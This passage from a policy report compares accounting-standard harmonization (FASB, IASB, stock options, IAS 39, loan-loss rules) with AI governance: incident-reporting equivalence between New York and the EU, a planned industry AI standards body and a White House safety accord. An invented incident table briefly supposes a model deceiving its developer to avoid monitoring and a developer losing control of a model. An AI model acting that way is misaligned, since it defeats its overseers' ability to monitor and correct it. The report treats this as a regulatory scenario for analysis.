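Neither clause defines "substantially equivalent". A federal rule identical to California's except that it allowed 18 days instead of 15 would fail rule-by-rule matching. It might pass an outcome test if the three extra days rarely changed what officials could do. A rule that required reports within 24 hours, but only after a death, would set a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. It should fail under either approach, because the states also want to know about models that deceive their developers, even when no one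 has been hurt yet.

For now, states have few federal rules to designate as equivalent to their own. Executive Order 14409 does not require incident reporting. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer would avoid reporting twice only if the new federal law had suitable reporting rules and the states designated them. In Europe, companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, but the Code was written for that Act. A company that wants to relate the Code to American law has to explain the connection itself, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

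Governments could also accept each other's tests of a model. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but mutual acceptance would mean that one institute relied on results the other had obtained alone. New York's law allows for this but does not encourage it. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer could cite a British government test, but the law would give that test no more weight than one by a private company.

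An institute that accepted a foreign result would also need the details of the test. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between two of the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluations, so a "pass" from another country would be hard to interpret without those details.

### Could Europe accept New York's incident reports?

An equivalence ruling on AI incident reports would need its own version of the investor test. A draft version, inferred from the accounting regime, would treat a foreign reporting rule as equivalent if a regulator relying on it would learn of the same dangerous incidents in time to take the same protective steps. The foreign authority should also share the reports and have a record of enforcing the rule, and the ruling should have an expiry date.

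Suppose a developer has signed the European Code of Practice and asks the Commission to accept reports made under New York's law. Its model exceeds both compute thresholds and operates in both places. The table applies the two sets of rules to four invented incidents.

| Incident | Deadline under the European Code | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report required |
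| A criminal uses the model to cut off a city's power, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | 2 days | No report required |
| The developer loses control of the model and one person dies | 10 days | 72 hours |
| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk but has not yet caused harm | No deadline listed | 72 hours |

New York's rule fails the test. European officials relying on it might not hear about the theft or the power cut, and so could not warn other developers or power companies in time. The Code would also fail if New York relied on it, because New York seeks reports of the deception before it leads to harm. Neither rule is stricter in every respect, so the wording in the American clauses wouldn't settle the matter.

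The Commission could follow CESR's approach and accept reports filed under New York's rules, subject to remedies. The developer could use its New York report for the death, but would send Europe a separate report of any theft of weights or serious disruption of infrastructure. This would save the developer little work, because only one of the four incidents is reportable under both sets of rules.

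The other conditions would also be hard to meet. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies but doesn't have to, so the Commission would first need an agreement to receive them. Because the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, New York is roughly where China was in 2007, with detailed rules but no record of applying them. The clause on civil penalties for failing to report an incident mentions only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related objection that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

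A temporary ruling, for instance one that expired at the end of 2028, could allow for this. From January 2028, New York's office must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, which would give the Commission some evidence. The summaries won't include incidents that developers failed to report, so the Commission would need to look for those separately. India's case also suggests starting the review well before the ruling expires, so that the Commission doesn't have to choose between a retroactive extension and a sudden cut-off.

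### People who can't price the difference

CESR could treat disclosure as a remedy because investors can act on what companies disclose. If they suspect that a foreign rule overstates a company's profit by 10%, they can offer less for the shares or buy something else. They can also spread their money over many companies, which limits their losses if one company's accounts are misleading.

People exposed to an AI catastrophe have none of these options. If a regulator accepts a foreign rule that allows weaker safeguards, the people who might die in a resulting attack carry the extra risk without agreeing to it or receiving anything in return. Telling them about the difference doesn't reduce the risk. The contrast with investors isn't absolute, since many savers own shares through pension funds they didn't choose. Voters can also replace a government that accepts weak AI rules, but they can't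 replace a foreign government, and a pathogen or cyberattack can cross borders.

A test that requires only similar results would therefore be too weak for safeguards. The regulator would have to show that the foreign rule protects people at least as well against each serious type of harm, because strict rules on hacking don't protect anyone from a biological weapon. Incident reporting is better suited to equivalence because the regulator reading a report can ask the developer for anything that is missing.

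## Writing one standard jointly

The European Commission accepted US GAAP partly because the FASB and the IASB were rewriting their standards together. They had agreed to do so in September 2002 at the FASB's offices in Norwalk, Connecticut. In the Norwalk Agreement, the boards committed to use their best efforts to make their existing standards compatible as soon as practicable, and then to coordinate their work to keep them compatible. Each board kept its own members, staff and vote, so a joint standard needed a majority on both.

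### The Norwalk programme

The boards began with narrow differences. They compared their two rules on each, and the board with the weaker rule usually adopted the other's. In 2005 the FASB adopted the IASB's treatment of changes in accounting method, under which a company restates its earlier years instead of reporting the whole effect as a gain or loss in the year of the change. In 2007 the IASB stopped letting companies expense the interest on money borrowed to build a plant, as BASF had done in its German accounts.

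Choosing the better rule doesn't help when both rules are poor, so in February 2006 the boards decided to write new standards together instead of aligning old ones that needed replacing. They listed eleven major topics and set goals for progress by 2008. They later aimed to finish the main projects by mid-2011, a date G20 leaders endorsed after the financial crisis. Three of the most important projects took much longer.

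| Project | Work began | Final standards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2002 | Both in May 2014 | Nearly identical |
| Leases | 2006 | IASB in January 2016, FASB in February 2016 | Similar balance sheets, different yearly costs |
| Loan losses | 2009 | IASB in July 2014, FASB in June 2016 | Different |

By 2013 the boards were finishing these projects and were not planning new ones on the same scale. That year the IASB set up an advisory forum of twelve standard-setters from around the world. The FASB had been the IASB's only partner in the Norwalk programme, and it joined the forum as one of the twelve.

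### Revenue: a joint success

Both boards were unhappy with their own revenue rules. US GAAP had separate rules for industries such as software and real estate, so companies could report different revenue from similar sales. IFRS had two short standards with little guidance on sales that bundle several things. Agreement was probably easier because neither board was defending rules it liked.

Under the joint standard, a company identifies the contract, the separate promises in it and the total price. It then divides the price among the promises in proportion to what each would cost on its own, and records each share as revenue when it fulfills that promise. Suppose a phone company gives a customer a "free" phone with a two-year plan at $50 a month, for a total of $1,200. Sold separately, the phone would cost $300 and the plan $1,200, so the phone accounts for a fifth of the combined price.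 The company therefore records $240 when it hands over the phone and $40 a month after that. Before the new standard, many phone companies would have recorded nothing for the phone and $50 a month for the service.

The boards published a discussion paper in 2008, a draft in 2010 and a second draft in 2011. The 2010 draft alone drew almost 1,000 comment letters, and the boards changed their minds on several points, including how to account for customers who might not pay. Under the 2010 draft, a company with a 60% chance of collecting $1 million would have recorded $600,000 in revenue, with no minimum probability of payment. Respondents objected to mixing credit losses with revenue. The boards moved those losses to a separate expense and later added a test that payment must be "probable". Consultation improved the standard in other ways, but here it created a new mismatch, because "probable"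 has different meanings in the two sets of rules.

The boards also set up a joint group to discuss questions from companies preparing to use the standard. In 2016, before most companies had used either version, each board amended its own and the two texts began to diverge. The FASB made more changes than the IASB. For example, an American company may treat shipping after the customer gains control of the goods as part of supplying them, while IFRS offers no such choice.

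### Leases: agreement on the debt but not the cost

The old lease rules let companies keep debt off their balance sheets by designing leases to fall just short of a numerical threshold. The boards agreed to end this. Under both new standards, a company that leases an aircraft or a shop for more than a year generally records an asset (the right to use it) and a debt (the payments it owes).

The IASB and the FASB disagreed about how much of a lease's cost to record in each year. The IASB regards every lease as borrowing to obtain an asset. The company therefore spreads the cost of the asset evenly and adds interest, which is highest at the start, when the debt is largest. The FASB thought that an ordinary rental differs from a financed purchase, so it kept a level yearly cost for ordinary rentals. Suppose a company pays $1 million at the end of each year for three years, with an interest rate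 of 10%.

| Year | Cost under IFRS | Cost under US GAAP, ordinary rental |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.08 million | $1.00 million |
| 2 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 3 | $0.92 million | $1.00 million |
| Total | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |

The FASB kept two kinds of lease, so it needed a line between them. Its guidance still treats 90% of the asset's value as a reasonable threshold. That threshold no longer lets companies keep debt off the balance sheet, but it can still affect the profit they report.

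The lease project dealt with the abuse that had worried investors most, companies hiding their lease debt, so calling it a failure is a little harsh. But the boards had set out to write one standard and ended up with two.

### Two loan-loss figures for one loan

Before the financial crisis, both sets of rules generally let a bank record a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. Critics said banks had recognized their losses too late. Both boards decided that banks should record expected losses earlier, but they disagreed about how much to record on the first day of a loan.

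Under US GAAP, a bank that makes a loan immediately records the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. Under IFRS 9, the international standard, it first records only the losses it expects from a possible default in the next twelve months. It moves to lifetime losses only when the loan's credit risk has "increased significantly" since the bank made the loan.

Suppose a bank lends $1 million for five years. It estimates a 1% chance that the borrower will default in the first year and a 6% chance that it will default at some point in the five years. A default would cost the bank $400,000. Ignoring interest and the timing of payments, the first-day figures are:

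- **IFRS:** 1% × $400,000 = $4,000
- **US GAAP:** 6% × $400,000 = $24,000

The American figure is six times as large, although both banks have the same loan and forecast. A few weeks later the borrower loses a major customer. The chance of default rises to 2% over the next twelve months and 9% over the life of the loan.

| | US GAAP | IFRS, if the increase is not "significant" | IFRS, if it is "significant" |
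|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $24,000 | $4,000 | |
| After the bad news | $36,000 | $8,000 | $36,000 |

The gap between the two systems now depends entirely on one threshold. If the bank decides that the increase is significant, the gap disappears, and if not, it grows to $28,000. IFRS 9 doesn't define "significantly" as a percentage. It presumes a significant increase once a payment is more than 30 days late, but a bank can argue against the presumption, and it is supposed to act on earlier warning signs. One bank might treat a 50% rise in the lifetime chance of default as significant, while another might wait until the chance has doubled. The first would record $36,000 on this loan and the second $8,000.

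The threshold also depends on the change in risk rather than its level. A loan with a steady 20% lifetime chance of default, including 4% in the next year, would need an allowance of only $16,000 under IFRS 9. A loan whose lifetime chance had risen from 2% to 8% would need $32,000 if the bank judged the increase significant, even though it is still much safer. The IASB can reasonably reply that the lender knew about the first loan's higher risk from the start and could charge more interest for it.

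IFRS 9 resembles a capability threshold in AI, since crossing it triggers heavier requirements. The American rule resembles applying full safeguards to every model from the start, which avoids arguments about the threshold but burdens harmless models too. The IASB's defence of measuring change works less well for AI. A developer that compares each new model only with existing ones can overlook a high level of risk, and the public is not compensated for bearing that risk as a lender is through a higher interest rate. These comparisons with AI are inferences.

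### Why the boards parted

The boards tried to agree on loan losses, publishing a joint proposal in January 2011 and then working on a model that sorted loans into three groups by how far their credit quality had fallen. The FASB withdrew in 2012, after Americans who had studied the model told it that the groups would be hard to understand, apply and audit. That December it proposed recognizing lifetime losses for all loans. The IASB kept the idea of a threshold and developed it into IFRS 9.

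The two boards disagreed about what an allowance should show. The IASB argued that a bank sets its interest rate partly to cover expected defaults. If it lends $1 million on fair terms, the loan is worth about $1 million, and recording a $24,000 loss on the first day makes the bank look poorer than it is. The FASB wanted the balance sheet to show the amount the bank expects to collect, and saw no good reason to leave out a default expected in the third year. It also worried that a trigger might again delay the recording of losses until trouble was obvious.

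American banks had also tended to hold larger allowances than banks elsewhere, so a twelve-month figure could have reduced some of those allowances when the boards wanted them to grow after the crisis. Each board faced pressure from its own banks, investors and regulators, and no higher body could choose between the two boards. After the SEC's staff declined in 2012 to recommend IFRS for American companies, the boards probably also had less to lose by going separate ways.

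Revenue was therefore a favourable case for joint writing, because both boards wanted to replace their own rules and had no deep disagreement about the standard's purpose. An attempt by AI developers to write a common threshold may be more like the loan-loss project, though this too is an inference. OpenAI looks at what a model can do and Google DeepMind looks at the harm that would follow, so they disagree about what a threshold should measure.

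### Committees and forums for AI standards

Several bodies already write common texts on AI safety. One is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which its member companies fund. It publishes technical advice that members don't have to follow, including the taxonomy of thresholds that lets each developer choose its own baseline.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, have had a joint AI committee since 2017. National standards bodies nominate the experts and cast the votes, and many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the result. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lets an organization obtain a certificate for how it manages AI. An auditor can check that the organization assesses its risks and assigns responsibility for them, but the standard doesn't set a level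 of biological or cyber capability that would call for stronger safeguards.

In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC writes standards for the AI Act. These can have more legal force, because a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Commission asked for the first set by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. The committee has worked mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so its work won't by itself produce a threshold for frontier models. Until a harmonised standard covers their duties, frontier developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which lets them choose their own thresholds.

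### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body with more power than the Frontier Model Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

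The idea goes back to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

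The planned authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn laboratories' existing voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. This last task is the closest to harmonization. For example, if several laboratories have promised to test their models for dangerous cyber abilities, the authority could specify the test, the number of runs and the computing budget.

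The working group is still discussing whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has the resources for all the testing that frontier models need. The authority would also write the criteria for which models need evaluation, so it would need its own threshold before it could compare anyone else's. The companies haven't settled who will be members or which developers the authority will cover.

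FINRA would be hard to copy. It is a private organization, but American law requires most brokerage firms to join, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. It can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The new authority's enforcement powers are still unknown. If no law required membership, a company that disliked a decision could presumably leave. The founders could write membership into contracts, or large customers could refuse to buy from companies outside the authority, but neither would bind companies as strongly as the law does for FINRA.

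### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile obtained promises from individual companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

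The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) summarizes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
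- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards as their models become more capable, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). According to the accord, laws might later make these steps compulsory, but for now Trump calls it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement, and describes the accord as a stopgap while there is no federal legislation.

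Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some experts objected to its vague language and its reliance on self-policing. They add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had already committed to it. The accord therefore changes less, but a shared list of duties can still help outsiders notice when one company falls behind.

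The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, published on 6 December.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
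| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The words "aim to" make the last item weaker than the others. Companies must hire the auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

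The commitment on standards matters most for harmonization. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The statement includes no commitment to a shared minimum, so each company may presumably write its own, although their regular meetings could still produce a common text.

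This affects what the public can learn from an audit. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose one company intends its filters to block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and another intends to block 80%. If both filters perform as planned, both companies could pass their audits, although the second lets through twenty times as many dangerous requests. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write, so clean reports on different companies mean roughly the same thing.

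The timing could also cause trouble, because the companies may write their minimum standards before they can read the government's assessment of the risks. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. If the advisers take most of that period, which ends around 12 February 2027, their report will come too late for the companies to use in writing the standards. The companies could revise the standards afterwards, but no deadline requires them to.

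### Who writes, pays, objects and enforces

The FASB and the IASB show what a standard-setter needs besides a well-written standard. The table compares them with the bodies and arrangements for AI.

| Body | Who writes | Who pays | Who can formally object | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Seven full-time members | Mainly listed companies, through a fee set under US law | Anyone, by commenting on drafts | The SEC |
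| IASB | Full-time members from several regions | Mostly voluntary contributors | Anyone, by commenting on drafts | National regulators |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff and member companies | Member companies | Members | Nobody |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Probably mostly the industry | Undecided | Undecided |
| European committee | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies, the Commission and the experts' employers | National bodies, governments and the European Parliament | Authorities under the AI Act, indirectly |
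| ISO and IEC committee | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies and the experts' employers | National bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | Each company | No procedure announced | Nobody outside the company |

American accountants once had an arrangement much like the one AI companies are planning. From 1959 to 1973 the Accounting Principles Board wrote the country's accounting rules. It belonged to the accountants' professional association, and its part-time members kept their jobs, mostly at accounting firms whose clients had to follow the rules. Critics doubted the board's independence and complained that it was slow to deal with abuses. Its replacement, the FASB, had full-time members who had to cut ties with their former employers.

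The argument for letting AI companies write the first standards is that they know the most about their models and have the computing power to run the tests. The IASB and the FASB dealt with a similar problem by taking advice from companies and auditors but keeping the vote for themselves. The Standards Authority could do the same if most of its board members had no financial interest in any developer. 李 reports that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is among the people being discussed for scientific adviser, though some of the candidates may not have been approached. A scientific adviser without a vote would not make the authority independent.

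It would be harder to keep an AI standards body independent of its funders. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need to hire talented people and pay for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Companies pay for the FASB too, but they can't withhold the fee when they dislike a standard. The IASB relies on voluntary contributions, which has already caused a dispute with the SEC. A fixed fee for every member, set several years in advance, would give an AI authority some of the FASB's protection even without a law.

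Anyone can comment on a draft accounting standard, whereas the planned dates under the accord include no public draft or comment period. Both accounting boards also hold their main discussions in public, and members who vote against a standard publish their reasons. These procedures don't guarantee a good result, as the word "probable" shows, but they let outsiders see why a board rejected an argument. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has objected that the real dispute is over who writes the rules. His objection is partly a competitor's complaint, but a public comment procedure would be a reasonable answer to it.

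Neither accounting board can punish a company. Their standards matter because regulators require companies to use them, so a private body can write an effective standard if somebody else enforces it. California and New York could provide some of that enforcement for AI. If a large developer wrote a common threshold into its published framework, the law would require the developer to follow it until the developer revised the framework.

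### Twelve years or four months

The boards took twelve years to write the revenue standard, and most large companies didn't have to use it until 2018. If AI developers had started writing a common threshold when Anthropic released the first safety framework in September 2023, and had worked at the same pace, they would finish in September 2035. By contrast, Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026. The six companies that signed the White House accord have 124 days from signing to put internal standards in place.

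A slow process would produce thresholds for models that have already been replaced, since even the simulated network attack test probably stopped distinguishing between the leading models within months. But part of the delay in accounting came from work that improved the standard, such as reading comments and testing drafts on complicated contracts. A threshold that six companies write in a few weeks will get little of this scrutiny, and frequent revisions make it hard to compare findings from year to year.

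Accountants have a faster procedure for narrow questions. Since 1984, the FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force has proposed answers on specific transactions, often within months, while the main standard stays in place. The FASB must approve each answer. AI developers could divide their work similarly, although this is an inference. A common standard would define the actor, the baseline and the harm, and would change rarely, only after public comment. A separate list would name the current tests, the number of runs and the passing scores, and a small technical group could update it every few months.

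The list would need its own safeguards, because changing a test's limit from one completed attack in ten runs to three in ten would move the threshold without changing the main standard. A comment period, even of two weeks, would give outsiders a chance to notice such a change. The group could also run the old and new tests on at least one model and publish both results, which would show whether the new test was stricter.

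## Lobbying over definitions

A common AI standard would have to define which developers it covers, what counts as harm and how to measure a model's abilities. Companies have good reason to lobby over those definitions. If a law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a model that took 9 × 10^25 falls outside it, and its developer doesn't need an exemption. Definitions also determine what a covered company has to count. In accounting, for example, they determine which costs reduce its profit.

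Definitions attract less attention than open exemptions. A legislator who proposes an exemption has to say who benefits, but a change to a formula can bring the same relief in a clause few outsiders read. In *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (2018), Bischof, Daske and Sextroh studied members of the US House of Representatives in two accounting debates. When the debate was technical, ties to the affected companies best explained who got involved. Ideology mattered more once the debate turned to visible consequences, such as bank bailouts or executives' pay.

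*Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) discusses 35 cases since the 1940s. It defines political lobbying as pressure on a standard-setter not to issue a proposed standard, usually backed by open or implied threats. In recent decades, American critics of a standard have increasingly turned to Congress for support.

### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Under American accounting rules in the early 1990s, a company recorded no expense for such an option, although the same pay in cash would have reduced its profit. In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate what the options were worth and record that amount as an expense.

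Companies had started to object before the draft appeared. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* describes more than 500 letters, a joint letter from the six largest accounting firms and a rally in Silicon Valley in March 1994. A memo for the rally told employees that "7 Bureaucrats" threatened their stock plans. The Senate voted almost unanimously for a resolution urging the FASB not to go ahead. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the proposal but now advised the board not to risk its future over it.

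In October 1995 the FASB settled for a standard that let companies report the cost of stock options in a footnote instead of subtracting it from profit. The board later explained that the opposition had "directly threatened the existence of the FASB" as an independent body, according to Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options*. Levitt told CFO, a finance magazine, that urging the board to back off was "the biggest mistake I made" at the SEC.

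The companies' main argument was that lower reported profits would make it harder to raise money. Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney tested this argument and summarized their results in *Stock-Based Compensation and the Cost of Capital*, published in strategy+business. They found that the 348 companies that wrote to oppose the rule were among the most cash-rich in the country, and that share prices did not fall on news of the proposal. The opponents' top executives also received more of their pay in options than executives at similar companies that had not written. For every option a lower-level employee received, a top executive received 709 at the opposing companies and 438 at the others.

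The steady share prices are weaker evidence than the pay figures, because investors may have doubted that the rule would ever take effect. The pay figures show who had the most to lose. They don't prove that executives acted to protect their pay, but they fit that explanation better than they fit a shortage of capital.

The FASB tried again to make companies expense stock options on 31 March 2004, after a series of accounting frauds had changed attitudes. By July, 753 companies had started to expense options or announced that they would (Lyke and Shorter, *Stock Options*, 2005). Technology companies still had a lot to lose. Expensing would have cut the 2003 profits of Nasdaq 100 companies by 44%.

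In 2003 a House bill to block the expensing of stock options altogether failed. Its successor required companies to expense options, but only those of the chief executive and the four other best-paid executives. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh found that the successor's new sponsors were more liberal than the earlier ones but had similar ties to the affected companies. The new sponsors could present the bill as a curb on executives' pay. The House passed it by 312 votes to 111 on 20 July 2004, according to NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible*.

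The House Committee on Financial Services' *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004) openly exempted small companies, as well as any company in its first three years after listing on a stock market. It also contained a less obvious exemption in its rules for valuing options. Companies had to report an option's "fair value" (the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on), but those that used a pricing model had to assume that the share price would never fluctuate (zero volatility).

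Most of an option's value comes from those fluctuations, because the holder gains if the price rises a lot and can let the option lapse if it falls. Suppose an employee has the option to buy a share in five years at today's price of $50. The interest rate is 4%, the company pays no dividends and the share's volatility is 40%. A standard pricing model gives the following values.

| Rule | Expense per option |
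|---|---|
| American rule before 1995 | $0 |
| FASB's 2004 proposal | About $21 |
| House bill | About $9 |

The remaining $9 is the interest the employee saves by paying later. No willing seller would accept $9 for something worth $21, so the formula contradicted the definition above it. Someone who read only the words "fair value" would have thought the House and the FASB wanted the same thing. The bill did provide for correcting the figure when an executive used the option, but that could be years later.

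Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reports that the bill died in the Senate, where banking committee chairman Richard Shelby opposed it. The FASB issued its standard in December 2004, this time with the SEC's full support. It also had international backing, because the IASB had adopted a similar standard in February.

As the companies had predicted, many of them cut back on options. In a 2005 Deloitte survey cited by Lyke and Shorter, 75% of senior executives said they were reducing the number of options they granted or had already done so. Ordinary employees lost the most. The cuts also suggest that some companies had favoured options because granting them didn't reduce reported profit.

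### Europe's carve-out from IAS 39

The EU's switch to IFRS in 2005 covered only the standards that the European Commission had adopted. The most disputed standard was IAS 39, which covers financial instruments such as loans and derivatives. Banks objected to its treatment of core deposits, money that customers can withdraw at any time but mostly leave in their accounts for years. Banks use derivatives to protect the value of this cheap funding against changes in interest rates.

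Suppose interest rates rise, so that a bank's derivative loses €2 million while its deposits become worth €2 million more to it. The bank is no worse off, but under IAS 39 it had to report the loss without the gain. The IASB reasoned that a bank can't value money it may have to repay today as if it were long-term debt.

The European Commission considered exempting banks from IAS 39, postponing the standard or adopting only part of it. In a memorandum, it rejected the exemption as far more extensive than removing a few provisions. On 19 November 2004 it adopted IAS 39 without the provisions that prevented banks from treating core deposits the way they wanted. The Commission could still say that Europe applied IAS 39. But GlobalCapital's *Proposed Changes To IAS 39 Lead To Regulatory Headache In Europe* had warned that the changes could create two accounting systems in Europe, one that required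 institutions to report financial instruments at market value and one that didn't.

The European Commission also removed a second part, which let companies report almost any financial item at its current market value. In its FAQ, the Commission attributed this carve-out to concerns at the European Central Bank and among banking supervisors, so it would be wrong to blame the banks for both removals.

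The Commissioner responsible, Frits Bolkestein, called the two carve-outs "purely temporary" in the European Commission's announcement. The Commission expected the IASB to amend the market-value option by December 2004 and the rules on deposits by September 2005. It lifted the first carve-out in November 2005 but acknowledged that the second still needed technical work. Long after the deadline, the EU's accounting advisers, EFRAG, were still collecting auditors' views on how banks used the second carve-out, in the paper *DRM Feedback around carve out perceptions and use*.

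### October 2008

*Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2017) reports that European politicians pressed the IASB to change the standard itself during the crisis. Banks had to report many of their securities at market prices, which had collapsed. In many countries the resulting losses also reduced regulatory capital, the cushion that a bank must keep to stay in business.

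On 13 October 2008, the IASB let banks move some financial assets into categories where falls in market price no longer counted. The board acted within days and skipped its usual public consultation. In its press release, it called the change "consistent with the request made by European leaders and finance ministers". The politicians had a reasonable argument, since US GAAP already allowed similar moves in rare cases.

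Banks could also backdate a reclassification if they made it by the end of October. Suppose a bond was worth €95 on 1 July and €80 in mid-October. A bank could reclassify it as of 1 July, at €95, and avoid reporting the €15 fall unless the borrower seemed unlikely to pay. Banks could therefore choose which bonds to reclassify after seeing which had lost value.

In a later paper, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske examined 302 banks from 39 countries. In 2008, 124 of them used the option, and 82 increased their regulatory capital by doing so. The table compares the gain with the effects of other measures at the same banks.

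| Measure in 2008 | Regulatory capital gained or saved (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Government support | 107.8 |
| Lower provisions for loan losses | 35.8 |
| New shares and other market transactions | 29.7 |
| Counting future tax savings as assets | 23.7 |
| Reclassification | 19.1 |
| Asset sales | 3.6 |

Reclassification provided about 9% of the total. The gain was small at most banks, but at a few it exceeded 1% of their risk-weighted assets, which is a lot for a bank close to the legal minimum. In 2009, without backdating, the gain was only €0.5 billion.

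The banks with the least capital to spare were the most likely to reclassify. Some regulators already ignored unrealized losses on certain securities when they calculated a bank's capital, so reclassifying those securities brought no benefit. Banks under these regulators were less likely to reclassify them, which is good evidence that banks used the option to protect their capital. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2012) had similarly concluded that banks used it to avoid reporting losses and incurring the cost of supervisory intervention.

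A bank's share price fell by about 1% when it announced that it would reclassify, unless it announced a guarantee or bailout at the same time. The option also gave banks no lasting help, and those that used it were in worse financial condition over the following years. This doesn't show that the option harmed them, since weak banks were the most likely to use it.

American politicians soon made similar demands of the FASB. One warned it, "If you do not act, we will", and in April 2009 the board relaxed its own rules on market values.

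### Who gets results

Companies can lose the main argument over a rule and still win on the details, as they did with goodwill, the premium a buyer pays for a business. Until 2001, American companies could account for some mergers by pooling, which kept goodwill off the books. Companies prized pooling because it made later profits look higher. By one estimate, AT&T paid between $50 million and $500 million to make its purchase of the computer company NCR qualify.

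In 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and to make companies spread the cost of goodwill over at most 20 years. About 60% of the companies that responded opposed abolishing pooling. Both houses of Congress held hearings in the spring of 2000. In May and September, two groups whose members included Cisco, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch discussed another approach with the board, in which companies would record a cost only when goodwill lost value. In October, 13 senators asked the board to wait. The FASB abolished pooling but accepted the groups' approach to goodwill.

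The 1999 proposal would have required a company with $400 million of goodwill to record an expense of at least $20 million a year. Under the final standard, the company records no expense until it finds that the goodwill has lost value. Because goodwill has no market price, that finding depends largely on the company's own estimates.

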